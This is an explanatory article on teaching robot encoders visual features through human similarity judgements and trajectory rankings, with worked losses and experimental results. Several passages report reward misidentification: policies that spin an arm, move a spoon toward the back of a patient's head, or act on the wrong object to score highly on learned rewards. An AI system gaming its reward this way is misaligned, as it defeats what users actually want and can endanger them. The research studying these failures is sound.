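# Similarity Triplets and Trajectory Rankings as Ways to Teach Robots Visual Features

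## Why a robot's visual features need human comparisons

In robot learning, an encoder is a neural network that turns a camera image, or a whole recorded behaviour, into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Inputs that the robot should treat alike should have embeddings that are close together. Robots need to compress images because they are large. A colour frame of only 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, and most of them describe the table, the wall behind it and the light. Everything the robot learns from its camera depends on the embedding, so the robot cannot learn about a property that the encoder drops, and its behaviour can depend on details that nobody wanted the encoder to keep.

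People can shape an encoder by comparing behaviours. They watch three videos of a robot and say which two are most alike, or they rank the videos from best to worst. *SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning; Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains encoders on similarity judgements, using robot and object positions rather than images. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains image encoders on rankings, with a method called Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL). Both groups begin by arguing that an encoder often keeps the wrong information when it learns what to keep as a side effect of other training.

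### How a reward comes to depend on the colour of a mug

In a scene from the SIRL paper, a household robot carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. Each run is a trajectory, a recording of one behaviour from start to finish as a sequence of states (positions and angles) or video frames. The user cares about the mug's height above the table and its distance from the laptop. Both are relevant features, meaning properties of behaviour that affect what the user wants in at least one task. If the user never cares about the mug's colour, then colour is a distractor, a visible property that doesn't affect what the user wants in any task.

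A reward function scores behaviour by how well it meets those wishes, and the robot looks for movements that score highly. When the robot has only images to go on, the reward function has to work from the embedding. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum,

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{height} + w_2 \cdot \text{distance from laptop} + w_3 \cdot \text{redness},$$

and the user would want $w_3$ to be zero. (A real embedding seldom has one tidy number per feature, but the sum is enough to show the problem.)

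A common way to learn a reward function is to show a person two trajectories, ask which is better (a preference query), and adjust the network until the chosen one scores higher. Suppose that in every pair the robot carried a red mug low and a blue mug high, and the user always picked the low one. A reward that depends only on height fits these answers perfectly, but so does one that depends only on redness. The network could learn either one from this data, and the second would give the highest score to a robot that swings a red mug past at shoulder height.

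In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately tied an irrelevant feature, colour, to the one the user cared about, size. In their simulated tasks, two cubes lay on a table and the simulated user always preferred the trajectory that handled the larger one. The larger cube had one fixed colour per task during training, and the researchers swapped the colours at test time. For the picking task, a reward learned from images ranked the right trajectory first in 83.3% of test pairs before the swap and 16.7% after it. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward was mostly following colour rather than size. For pulling, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3%. With low-dimensional states as input instead of images, the same swap reduced accuracy from 98% to 54% for picking and only from 100% to 86.7% for pulling, which suggests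 that learning from images makes the problem considerably worse. The test is harsh, though, because a coincidence that holds in every training pair is probably rarer in practice than one that holds in most.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, found signs of the same thing without deliberately introducing a coincidence. They trained a reward directly on 150 simulated rankings of a robot arm pushing objects, then mapped which image patches contributed most to the embedding. The arm and the background stood out. With 300 rankings, some of the emphasis moved to the objects, but the arm still contributed heavily. I would not rely heavily on such maps, since a patch can contribute to an embedding without changing the score much.

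A learned reward can score well on test comparisons and still teach a robot the wrong behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 52,326 simulated preferences per task, with states as input. In one task, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. The learned reward ordered 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, yet a robot that optimised it reached the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for a robot trained on the true reward. The first robot instead folded its arm and spun fast, which the learned reward scored very highly. In a feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted the preferences about as well as the plain distance did. A robot that optimised the signed distance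 moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs and shared their coincidences, whereas optimisation leads the robot to behaviour that neither set contained.

This failure is closely related to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents could learn to run right rather than to get the coin. The training reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, whereas the reward itself is wrong in the cases that Tien and colleagues studied.

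Larger models have not solved the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, warn that rewards built on generic visual features can respond to camera shifts, lighting and background. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, fine-tuned a robot policy (the program that picks its actions) against a learned visual reward for opening a drawer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object, and the effect reappeared on a physical robot. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots and found that the moment-by-moment scores tracked how far an execution had run more closely than they tracked the actual state of the task.

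### The wishes change, the features mostly stay

Bobu and colleagues argue in the SIRL paper that features and reward are separate things to learn. When the robot carries the user's favourite mug, the user wants it close to the table so that it won't break if it slips. When steam from a hot meal disturbs the robot's perception, the user wants a wide clearance instead. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, but one that holds only an espresso can go right next to it and leave the rest of the table free. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the sum above therefore change in size and even sign from one day to the next, while the features, height and distance from the laptop, stay the same.

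This suggests splitting the learning into two steps. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $\tau$ is a trajectory, the reward is $R(\phi(\tau))$. The robot learns $\phi$ once, from answers meant to teach features, and then learns a new $R$ for each user or task. With a good $\phi$, the robot has little left to learn in the second step, such as the two weights in the mug example.

The cube experiment offers some independent support. Hwang and colleagues also trained one encoder on four tasks together, with the larger cube red in two of them and blue in the other two. After the colour swap, average accuracy from images was about 71%, compared with 32% for four separately trained rewards. But with only two tasks, accuracy on picking stayed at 16.7% even though the colours differed between them, presumably because the reward could still give colour opposite weights in the two tasks. Sharing an encoder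 helps when the tasks happen to break the coincidence between colour and size, but that can't be relied on.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the range of tasks, so whoever answers the comparison questions has to have that range in mind. A new user may care about the tilt of a mug, which an encoder trained on other people's answers may have dropped. If the user's favourite mug is the red one, colour is no longer a distractor, because the robot can use it to decide how low to carry the mug.

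Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, put the aim into a formula. Let $\phi_H$ be the person's own internal representation of a scene and $\phi_R$ the robot's encoder, with $o_H$ and $o_R$ for what each of them observes. Their measure of agreement is

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R).$$

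The first term measures how well a simple linear map $F$ can recover the person's representation from the robot's embedding, summed over situations $s$. An encoder that has lost the height of the mug does badly on this term. The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every number in the embedding, which discourages extra dimensions for details like the mug's colour. The robot can't observe the person's representation $\phi_H$ directly, so it has to learn about it by asking questions.

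### Why the answers have to come from people

Some ways of training an encoder take less effort than collecting human comparisons, but they work only up to a point. Tian and colleagues tried three off-the-shelf encoders, trained on photographs or first-person video, in a simulated task where an arm should push rectangular blocks together and the colour of the blocks is a distractor. They built a reward on each encoder by matching the robot's video to an expert's. The rank correlation between these rewards and the simulated user's true reward was between −0.17 and 0.08, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also tested an encoder trained to line up the stages of 500 demonstration videos, in a toy world with a zone the user wanted the robot to avoid. Its reward rose as the object neared the goal, including in videos where the robot broke the user's rule. Progress toward a goal is easy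 to extract from demonstrations, but a measure of progress may reflect little of what else the user wants.

Language is the more serious alternative to comparisons. Li and colleagues train one encoder that receives the written instruction and stores what the instruction leaves out, then train a second to recover the instruction's information from video. On 12 simulated tasks, robots trained with the resulting reward succeeded 94.3% of the time, against 65.2% for the best rival learned reward. But "bring me the coffee" contains nothing about height or laptops, and it is hard to see how the method would single those out. Hwang and colleagues instead attach a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". In the two-task image experiment, this raised picking accuracy after the colour swap from 16.7% to 70.7%. Where users can name their reasons, this may well work better than comparisons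 alone, but according to the SIRL paper, they may not always be able to. Comparisons require only a judgement, so users don't have to name the features behind it.

### Two questions about the same three videos

Suppose the robot shows its user three recordings.

| Video | Mug colour | Height above table | Distance from laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 5 cm | 60 cm |
| 2 | blue | 10 cm | 55 cm |
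| 3 | red | 40 cm | 15 cm |

A similarity query shows the user three trajectories and asks which two are most alike. The user picks 1 and 2, where the mug travels low and well clear of the laptop. An encoder trained on generic images might well have paired 1 with 3 because both show a red mug, and the user's answer corrects that pairing. The robot can't learn from this answer whether carrying the mug low is good.

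The other request is for a trajectory ranking, an ordering from best to worst. The user ranks the videos 1, 2, 3 on the favourite-mug day and 3, 2, 1 on the day of the steaming meal, but would still call videos 1 and 2 the most alike. The robot can learn from a ranking which behaviour is better, but only for what the user wants that day.

Both answers are evidence against colour being what the user cares about. The user paired a red mug with a blue one, and ranked the videos red, blue, red, an order that no reward based on colour alone could produce. A preference query on videos 2 and 3 would have been less informative, because a user who chose video 2 might prefer low mugs, mugs kept away from the laptop, or blue mugs. Height and distance from the laptop change together across all three videos, so we can't tell from either answer which of them matters to the user.

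The two main papers, SIRL and RAPL, use the word "triplet" differently. In SIRL, a triplet is three trajectories together with a person's choice of the two most alike. In RAPL, a person ranks three videos by preference, and the method infers similarity from the order by assuming that the second-best video resembles the best one more than the worst does. The 150 triplets that Tian and colleagues report training on are therefore 150 preference rankings, with no direct judgments of similarity. In the mug example, the change in the user's wishes between the two days reverses the RAPL triplet but leaves the SIRL triplet the same.

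Anyone choosing between similarity triplets and trajectory rankings has to know what each answer reveals about the relevant features beyond the day or task for which the user gave it. They also have to consider how long each answer takes the user and how many answers a usable encoder needs. Users also contradict themselves. Someone who picks videos 1 and 2 as the most similar of three in the morning may pick 2 and 3 in the evening, or reverse a ranking for no reason the robot can detect, and the encoder has to learn from both answers.

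## How similarity answers train an encoder

SIRL's similarity query comes from psychology, where researchers have long wanted to measure how similar people find two things. If people rate similarity from one to a hundred, they use the scale differently, and the same person's ratings drift with the order in which the objects appear. Agarwal, Wills and colleagues (2007) argue that the numbers are unreliable but their ranking is fairly consistent, so in *Generalized Non-metric Multidimensional Scaling* they used only comparisons, such as "this pair is more alike than that one". A yes-or-no question ("are these two similar?") doesn't solve the problem, because each person has to set their own threshold for "similar". Bobu and colleagues give this as their reason for showing users three trajectories rather than two.

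Researchers ask people about three items in one of two ways. The first is the question used in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (Tamuz, Liu and colleagues, 2011), "is a more similar to b or to c?" Here a is the anchor, the item people compare with the other two. The second is the odd-one-out task, in which people pick the item least like the other two, and so also pick the two most alike. It has no anchor and, as *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons* (2023) notes, three possible answers. The task is fairly old, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 study that used it to examine colour concepts in patients who had lost the ability to read (pure alexia) and had trouble naming colours.

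The best-known use of the task is with photographs of objects. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for the main dimensions people use to compare everyday things. Participants saw three objects chosen at random from 1,854 and picked the odd one out, so they never had to describe a dimension in words. A later version, used in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, describes each object by 66 numbers learned from 4.7 million answers. Many of the dimensions, such as "red", "round" and "animal-related", are easy to interpret.

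"Red" is among them, which matters for robots because it means people count colour when nobody has told them what the comparison is for. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025) compared eight similarity tasks and found that with natural photographs, choice tasks such as odd-one-out captured both how things look and what they are. A user who answers by looks alone will teach the robot's encoder to keep the mug's colour.

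### From answers to a map

Let $d(A,B)$ be the distance between trajectories $A$ and $B$ on a map where similar things lie close together. If a user says that $A$ and $B$ are the most alike of three, the map has to satisfy two inequalities:

$$d(A,B) < d(A,C) \quad\text{and}\quad d(A,B) < d(B,C).$$

The answer does not determine whether $C$ is closer to $A$ or to $B$. Ignoring ties, the three distances can be ordered in six ways, and this answer rules out four. The weaker answer "$A$ is more like $B$ than $C$" gives only the first inequality and rules out three.

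Suppose $B$ and $C$ already have positions on a sheet of paper and $A$ doesn't. The first inequality places $A$ on $B$'s side of the line halfway between $B$ and $C$. The second places it inside the circle around $B$ that passes through $C$. Each further answer comparing $A$ with other items shrinks this region, until $A$'s position is nearly fixed. Ordinal embedding searches for positions for all the items at once that agree with as many answers as possible.

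Agarwal and colleagues tried this on 55 materials, including metals, paints and fabrics. They showed people pictures of the same toy rabbit in three materials and asked whether the middle one was more like the left or the right. From 15,000 answers by 75 people, they obtained a map with almost all of its variation in two dimensions. One tracked brightness and the other ran from glossy to matte, although nobody had asked about either. Predictions from the map were wrong for 21.3% of held-out answers, compared with 37.5% for predictions from physical measurements of how each material reflects light. The measurements described the reflections in much more detail, but distances between them were a poor guide to what people found similar, as are distances between a robot's raw camera images.

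People can also use knowledge that isn't in the image. Tamuz and colleagues asked people which lower-case letters were most alike, and the resulting map reflected the difference between vowels and consonants.

### What the answers leave open

Rotating, flipping, shifting or enlarging a map doesn't change which of two distances is larger, so a map that agrees with every answer still agrees after any of these changes. The answers therefore fix relative distances but not the directions of the axes, and the first number in an embedding might mix the mug's height with its distance from the laptop. This does little harm, because a reward function that takes weighted sums of the numbers can undo a rotation or a flip.

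Scale is more awkward. A map can shrink until all its points are nearly on top of each other and still satisfy every inequality. Agarwal and colleagues prevent this with a margin, requiring the larger squared distance to exceed the smaller by at least 1. The 1 is arbitrary, and any positive number would do. Since people contradict each other, no map can meet every requirement, so the method lets each one fall short and looks for the map with the smallest total shortfall. If someone judged $i$ to be more like $j$ than $k$, the shortfall is

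$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 - \lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2 + 1\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the position of item $i$. This is already a triplet loss, a training objective that pulls two similar items together and pushes a third away by a margin. SIRL uses the same expression with an adjustable margin and with a neural network choosing the positions.

### How many answers a map needs

There are 161,700 ways to choose three trajectories from 100, and each set gives three questions like "is a more like b or c?", because any of the three can be a. That makes 485,100 questions. The number of questions grows with the cube of the number of trajectories, but if the map has few dimensions, most of the answers follow from the others.

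Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, proved that mapping $n$ items in $d$ dimensions takes at least on the order of $dn\log n$ answers. Their proof adds one item at a time. If $k$ items already have positions, the boundaries halfway between each pair divide the space into on the order of $k^{2d}$ regions, and the new item could be in any of them. A question with two possible answers can at best halve the possibilities, so finding the right region takes on the order of $d\log k$ questions. Adding these up over all the items gives $dn\log n$.

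That is a minimum. Jamieson and Nowak show that if the map has to get every comparison right, randomly chosen questions require on the order of $n^3$, which is almost all the possible questions, because a few particular questions define the borders of a region and a random draw will probably miss some of them. They propose asking a question only when earlier answers don't already imply its answer, and conjecture that this brings the number back to about $dn\log n$. Their simulations with up to 30 items fit the conjecture, but they did not prove it.

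A robot can tolerate a few wrong comparisons, which makes random questions much more attractive. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) proved that on the order of $dn\log n$ random answers, some of them wrong, are enough to build a map that predicts new answers almost as well as the true map. The bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so halving the bound takes four times as many answers.

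*Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) suggests starting with $dn\log n$ answers, or twice that, and collecting more if the error keeps falling. With natural logarithms, this comes to about 920 answers for 100 trajectories in two dimensions and about 2,760 in six. Going from 100 trajectories to 1,000 multiplies the count by 15. An odd-one-out answer gives two inequalities instead of one, which should reduce the number of questions somewhat but not change how that number grows with trajectories and dimensions. The photograph project collected 4.7 million answers, about five times what the rule gives for 1,854 objects in 66 dimensions, but less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible sets of three.

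### From a map to an encoder

Ordinal embedding only places items that people have compared. The system that Tamuz and colleagues built received only an identification number for each image, not the image itself, so every new object needed its own round of questions, which cost about 15 cents. That is fine for a catalogue of floor tiles, but a robot deciding how to move may consider thousands of trajectories that nobody has seen, and it can't stop to ask about each one.

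SIRL therefore trains an encoder $\phi$ that computes a position from the trajectory itself. The distance between two trajectories is the squared distance between their embeddings,

$$d(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\lVert\phi(\tau_1)-\phi(\tau_2)\rVert_2^2,$$

and for an anchor $\tau_A$, a similar (positive) trajectory $\tau_P$ and a dissimilar (negative) one $\tau_N$, the triplet loss with margin $\alpha$ is

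$$L_{\text{trip}}(\tau_A,\tau_P,\tau_N)=\max\left(d(\tau_A,\tau_P)-d(\tau_A,\tau_N)+\alpha,\;0\right).$$

The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least $\alpha$ in squared distance. Since a similarity query has no anchor, Bobu and colleagues use each of the two chosen trajectories as the anchor in turn and add the results. If the user pairs $A$ with $B$, the loss for that answer is

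$$L=L_{\text{trip}}(A,B,C)+L_{\text{trip}}(B,A,C),$$

with one term for each of the two inequalities.

Suppose the encoder puts $A$ at $(0,0)$, $B$ at $(1,0)$ and $C$ between them at $(0.5,0)$, and the margin is 0.5. The squared distance is 1 from $A$ to $B$ and 0.25 from $C$ to either of them. Each term is then $1-0.25+0.5=1.25$, and the total loss is 2.5. Training reduces the loss by moving each point against its gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

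| Point | Before | Gradient along the line | After a step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | −3 | 0.3 |
| $B$ | 1 | +3 | 0.7 |
| $C$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

$A$ and $B$ move towards each other, and the total loss falls to 1.24. $C$ stays where it is because it is exactly halfway between them, so the pushes away from $A$ and $B$ cancel. If $C$ had started slightly above the line between $A$ and $B$, both would have pushed it further up. The margin sets the scale of the distances, which the similarity answers don't determine. If $A$ and $B$ end up in the same place, for example, the loss reaches zero when $C$ is about 0.71 away, the square root of the margin.

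The example also shows why SIRL needs both anchors. With $A$ as the only anchor, the same step would move $C$ away from $A$, from 0.5 to 0.6, but closer to $B$, and the user's answer requires $C$ to be far from both. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) uses a symmetric loss for the same reason. Its triplets come instead from users who browsed videos, sounds and head movements while customising a robot. The method treated two behaviours that a user had explored, or two that the user had ignored, as more alike than an explored one and an ignored one.

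In practice, an encoder can't move one point by itself. Training changes the network's weights, and the embeddings of all trajectories change with them. Take the three mug videos again, with a red mug at 5 cm, a blue one at 10 cm and a red one at 40 cm, and imagine an encoder with only two weights. It outputs $a$ times the height, in tens of centimetres, and $b$ times the colour, with 1 for red and 0 for blue. The squared distances are

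$$d(1,2)=0.25a^2+b^2,\qquad d(1,3)=12.25a^2,\qquad d(2,3)=9a^2+b^2.$$

The user picks videos 1 and 2. As long as both terms of the loss are above zero, they add up to $b^2-20.75a^2+2\alpha$, so training makes $a$ larger and $b$ smaller. The encoder becomes more sensitive to height and less sensitive to colour for every trajectory, including those nobody has judged.

One such answer won't remove colour completely, though. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is already zero at $a=0.4$ and $b=1$, so this triplet stops changing either weight. To shrink $b$ further, the robot needs a closer comparison, such as a red and a blue mug at 10 cm and another red one at 15 cm. If the user still pairs the first two, the loss is above zero again and training reduces $b$.

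Because every answer changes the whole encoder, the rule of thumb for maps doesn't apply directly to encoders. Bobu and colleagues built their simulated robot-arm trajectories from 10,000 pairs of start and end points and trained on at most 1,000 randomly drawn queries, which contain at most 3,000 different trajectories. Under the rule, placing 10,000 items in six dimensions, the size of SIRL's embedding, would take about 550,000 answers. With 1,000 answers, the encoder recovered the simulated user's features better than the alternatives, though far from perfectly. The number of answers an encoder needs depends on the network and on how varied the trajectories are, and the map results don't cover either factor.

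### Learning which behaviour is better

Two users who care only about the mug's height, one wanting it low and the other high, would answer every similarity query alike, so SIRL learns which behaviour is better in a second stage. It freezes the encoder, which means that its weights no longer change, and trains the reward function $R$ on preference queries. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice:

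$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\phi(\tau_1))}}{e^{R(\phi(\tau_1))}+e^{R(\phi(\tau_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts $R$ to make the user's choices as probable as possible.

Bobu and colleagues used 10 to 190 preference queries for each new reward in simulation, and 70 for each person's reward in their study with real users. Even with the features already learned, a new reward thus took dozens of answers rather than two or three, partly because $R$ was a small neural network with more than two weights to learn.

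Freezing also keeps the encoder from relearning features it should ignore. If every low mug in those 70 queries happened to be red, an encoder that was still learning could start to respond to colour again. SIRL did better frozen, but the encoders Bobu and colleagues trained in other ways did better when they could keep changing, presumably because they still lacked some features the reward needed. However, a frozen encoder can't recover a feature it has lost, no matter how many preference queries the user answers.

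### What changes with video

SIRL's encoder received positions and rotations even in the user study, where people watched an animation of the robot arm. In the simulated version, each trajectory was 21 states of 97 numbers, joined into a single list of 2,037. The list didn't include the colour of a mug or the light in the room, so the experiments didn't test whether similarity answers can make an encoder ignore them.

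Video makes the list over 120 times as long, since twenty-one colour frames of 64 by 64 pixels hold 258,048 numbers. Each place in a fixed list also always stands for the same moment, so if one recording starts a second later than another, the network compares the reach in the first with the wait in the second. The recordings may also differ in length, but SIRL's network only accepts trajectories of one length.

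One remedy is to encode each frame separately and pool the results, for instance by averaging them. This works for videos of any length and is less sensitive to a late start. But averaging ignores the order of the frames, so a video of a robot lifting a mug gets the same embedding as that video played backwards.

A recurrent network keeps track of the frames' order by reading them one at a time and updating a memory after each. Bobu and colleagues suggest an LSTM, a common recurrent network, for trajectories of varying length. *A representational framework for learning and encoding structurally enriched trajectories* (2025) combined an image version of the LSTM with a triplet loss and obtained embeddings that grouped similar interactions together, though not cleanly. The positive was a frame from the same interaction as the anchor and the negative was a frame from a different one, so the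 training didn't depend on anyone's judgement of similarity. This result is evidence that a triplet loss can train a recurrent video encoder, but not that a few hundred odd-one-out answers would be enough.

The remaining option is to keep an embedding for every frame and match the frames of one video to those of the other. The distance between the videos is then the total distance between matched frames. The triplet loss uses only distances, so it can stay the same. But SIRL's reward function takes one short list of numbers per video as input, which this method doesn't produce. The robot would need another way to score behaviour, such as how closely it matches an expert's video, which Tian and colleagues use.

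## How trajectory rankings train an encoder

Methods that learn from rankings usually train the encoder and the reward function together, whereas SIRL trains the encoder first. A single network takes in a video and produces a score. Its last layer or two act as the reward function and the earlier layers act as the encoder, so an answer about which behaviour is better also changes which features the encoder keeps.

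### The loss for one pair

Suppose the network gives trajectory $A$ a score of 1 and trajectory $B$ a score of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the user prefers $A$ is $e^1/(e^1+e^0)$, or about 0.73. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the user's actual answer,

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{R(\tau_+)}}{e^{R(\tau_+)}+e^{R(\tau_-)}},$$

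where $\tau_+$ is the trajectory the user preferred and $\tau_-$ is the other one.

| User prefers | Probability under the model | Loss | Gradient on $A$'s score | Gradient on $B$'s score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.73 | 0.31 | −0.27 | +0.27 |
| $B$ | 0.27 | 1.31 | +0.73 | −0.73 |

Training moves each trajectory's score in the direction opposite to the loss gradient. A ranking that agrees with the model's slightly widens the gap between the two trajectories' scores, while one that disagrees narrows it almost three times as fast.

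Unlike the triplet loss, cross-entropy never reaches zero. The loss is still 0.007 at a lead of 5 points, so as long as the answers agree with each other, training keeps widening the gaps using whatever features help.

### Rankings of three or more

Longer rankings are usually split into pairs. A ranking of $m$ trajectories contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so three trajectories give 3 pairs and twelve give 66.

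The Plackett–Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce, treats the ranking as a series of choices instead. The user picks the best trajectory, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three trajectories with scores $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, the probability of the order 1, 2, 3 is

$$P(1\succ2\succ3)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}+e^{R_3}}\cdot\frac{e^{R_2}}{e^{R_2}+e^{R_3}}.$$

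With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With three trajectories scored 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them from highest to lowest score is $0.67\times0.73$, or about 0.49. Multiplying the three pair probabilities instead gives 0.47. The results differ because splitting the ranking into pairs treats them as independent answers, which leaves about 13% of the probability for circular outcomes (such as 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1) that no ranking can contain. The difference is probably minor for training an encoder, since both losses favour scores that put the videos in the user's order. Pairs also work when the user has ranked only some of the videos against each other, and all the ranking methods below use them.

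### From the score back to the encoder

Take the simplest reward function, a weighted sum $R=w^{\top}\phi(\tau)$. The gradient of the loss on the preferred trajectory's embedding is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi(\tau_+)}=-(1-P)\,w,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the user's answer. The gradient on the other embedding is the same with the sign reversed. One embedding moves along $w$ and the other moves the opposite way, so the answer has no direct effect on any other direction in the embedding. A similarity answer, by contrast, can pull two embeddings together in every direction in which they differ.

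The two-weight mug encoder from the previous section shows what this does to a distractor. It outputs $a$ times the height, in tens of centimetres, and $b$ times the colour, with 1 for red and 0 for blue. Both $a$ and $b$ start at 1, and both reward weights start at 0. The user prefers a red mug at 10 cm to a blue one at 20 cm because the red one is lower. With a step size of 1, the first step sets the reward weight on height to −0.5 and the weight on colour to +0.5. The red mug now leads by one point of reward, as $A$ did above. In the second step the gradient reaches the encoder, and $a$ and $b$ both rise to about 1.13.

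The encoder's sensitivity to colour and to height has increased by the same amount, because the two predicted the answer equally well. A blue mug at 10 cm and a red one at 20 cm now get the same score. If the colour input for red had been 2 instead of 1, the first step alone would have made the reward favour the higher, red mug. What the encoder learns therefore depends on the size of an input as well as its meaning. This may be part of why image-based rewards failed so badly in the cube experiment, because a change of colour alters every pixel of the cube.

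A pair in which the preferred, lower mug is blue would push $b$ back down. So whether the encoder keeps colour depends on which videos the user happened to compare, even if the user never makes a mistake.

### T-REX and what followed it

This way of learning rewards from ranked recordings goes back to T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) tested it on Atari video games. Earlier work on the same games had collected thousands of comparisons while the agent was learning. T-REX needed only twelve recordings per game, all made before training and ranked by their true game scores.

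Sixty-six pairs are very few for training a network that takes pixels as input, so Brown and colleagues cut the recordings into clips of 50 to 100 observations and trained on 6,000 pairs of clips for most games. Each clip inherited the rank of its recording, so some labels were wrong, for example when a good player's worst moment was paired with a poor player's best. The clip from the better recording never started earlier in the game than the other clip. This encouraged rewards that rise as the game progresses, but it must also have made anything that changes with time useful for predicting which clip ranked higher.

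The network scored stacks of four frames and added up the scores over a clip. The layer just before its output had 64 units, which correspond to the embedding. Brown and colleagues masked the game score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't use them as shortcuts, and in some games they also hid items such as an oxygen meter. They could do this because they knew where the shortcuts were on the screen, whereas someone setting up a household robot would have to find the equivalents in a kitchen.

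An agent that optimised the learned reward beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best recording. It scored nothing in Hero, where the best recording scored 13,235, and in Pong the reward came to favour long games with no clear winner. The robot tests were three simulated walking and running tasks with states as input. T-REX usually did better than the recordings, but with one set of recordings of a four-legged robot it covered 7 units of distance, compared with 55 for the best recording.

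T-REX also gave mostly comparable results without human rankings, when Brown and colleagues ordered the robot recordings by when a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts are better. Much of the later work has also replaced human rankers. *RoboReward* (2026) lists several projects that get comparisons or ratings from vision-language models, which take in both images and text. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, using comparisons that needed no human annotators. For example, a success counted as better than a failure, and a recording played forwards counted as better than one partly rewound. They cut every video to eight frames so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality.

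Robometer takes both videos as input and predicts which one does the task better, while also learning to estimate progress. Adding the comparisons made it better at telling successful attempts from poor ones, even when all the original recordings were expert ones. But these automatic labels don't indicate how far a user wants the mug kept from the laptop. RAPL, Tian and colleagues' method, keeps the user's rankings but turns them into similarity constraints on the encoder.

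### Accurate rankings and useless rewards

Tien and colleagues tested this kind of training under nearly ideal conditions, apart from using states instead of images. They took a well-trained simulated robot and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, which produced trajectories of widely varying quality. They then used the true reward function to label every possible pair without error. Even the largest dataset came from only 324 trajectories, so any chance pattern among them recurred across its pairs.

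Each cell below gives the learned reward's accuracy on unseen pairs, followed by how often a robot that optimised it succeeded.

| Task | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 93.9% / 4.0% | 96.2% / 5.3% | 96.6% / 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 89.1% / 5.7% | 96.0% / 43.7% | 97.6% / 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 86.9% / 0.0% | 91.8% / 0.3% | 92.8% / 1.3% | 97.0% |

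More data helped a lot in feeding but hardly at all in the other two tasks. The learned reward was higher for the bad behaviour than for the good, so a poor search for good behaviour can't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the robot that spun its arm scored 45.0 and the robot that usually reached the target scored 3.4.

Distractors made the error worse. The true reward for reaching depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. Performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues left in more of these distractors, and improved drastically when they removed all of them. Removing distractors did not help in feeding, because the main error there was the network's use of a relevant feature, the signed distance to the mouth.

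Missing information did even more damage. When the network's inputs left out the food, the robot moved the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward, with the same inputs missing, still succeeded 99% of the time. The robot could therefore feed someone without this information, but the network needed it to learn why one trajectory was better than another. An encoder that drops a relevant feature deprives the reward function of information in the same way.

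The robot's behaviour also got much worse when a simulated user labelled just under 3% of pairs wrongly, even though accuracy on test pairs stayed high. Larger networks did not reliably fix the problem, and they tended to do worse on the small datasets.

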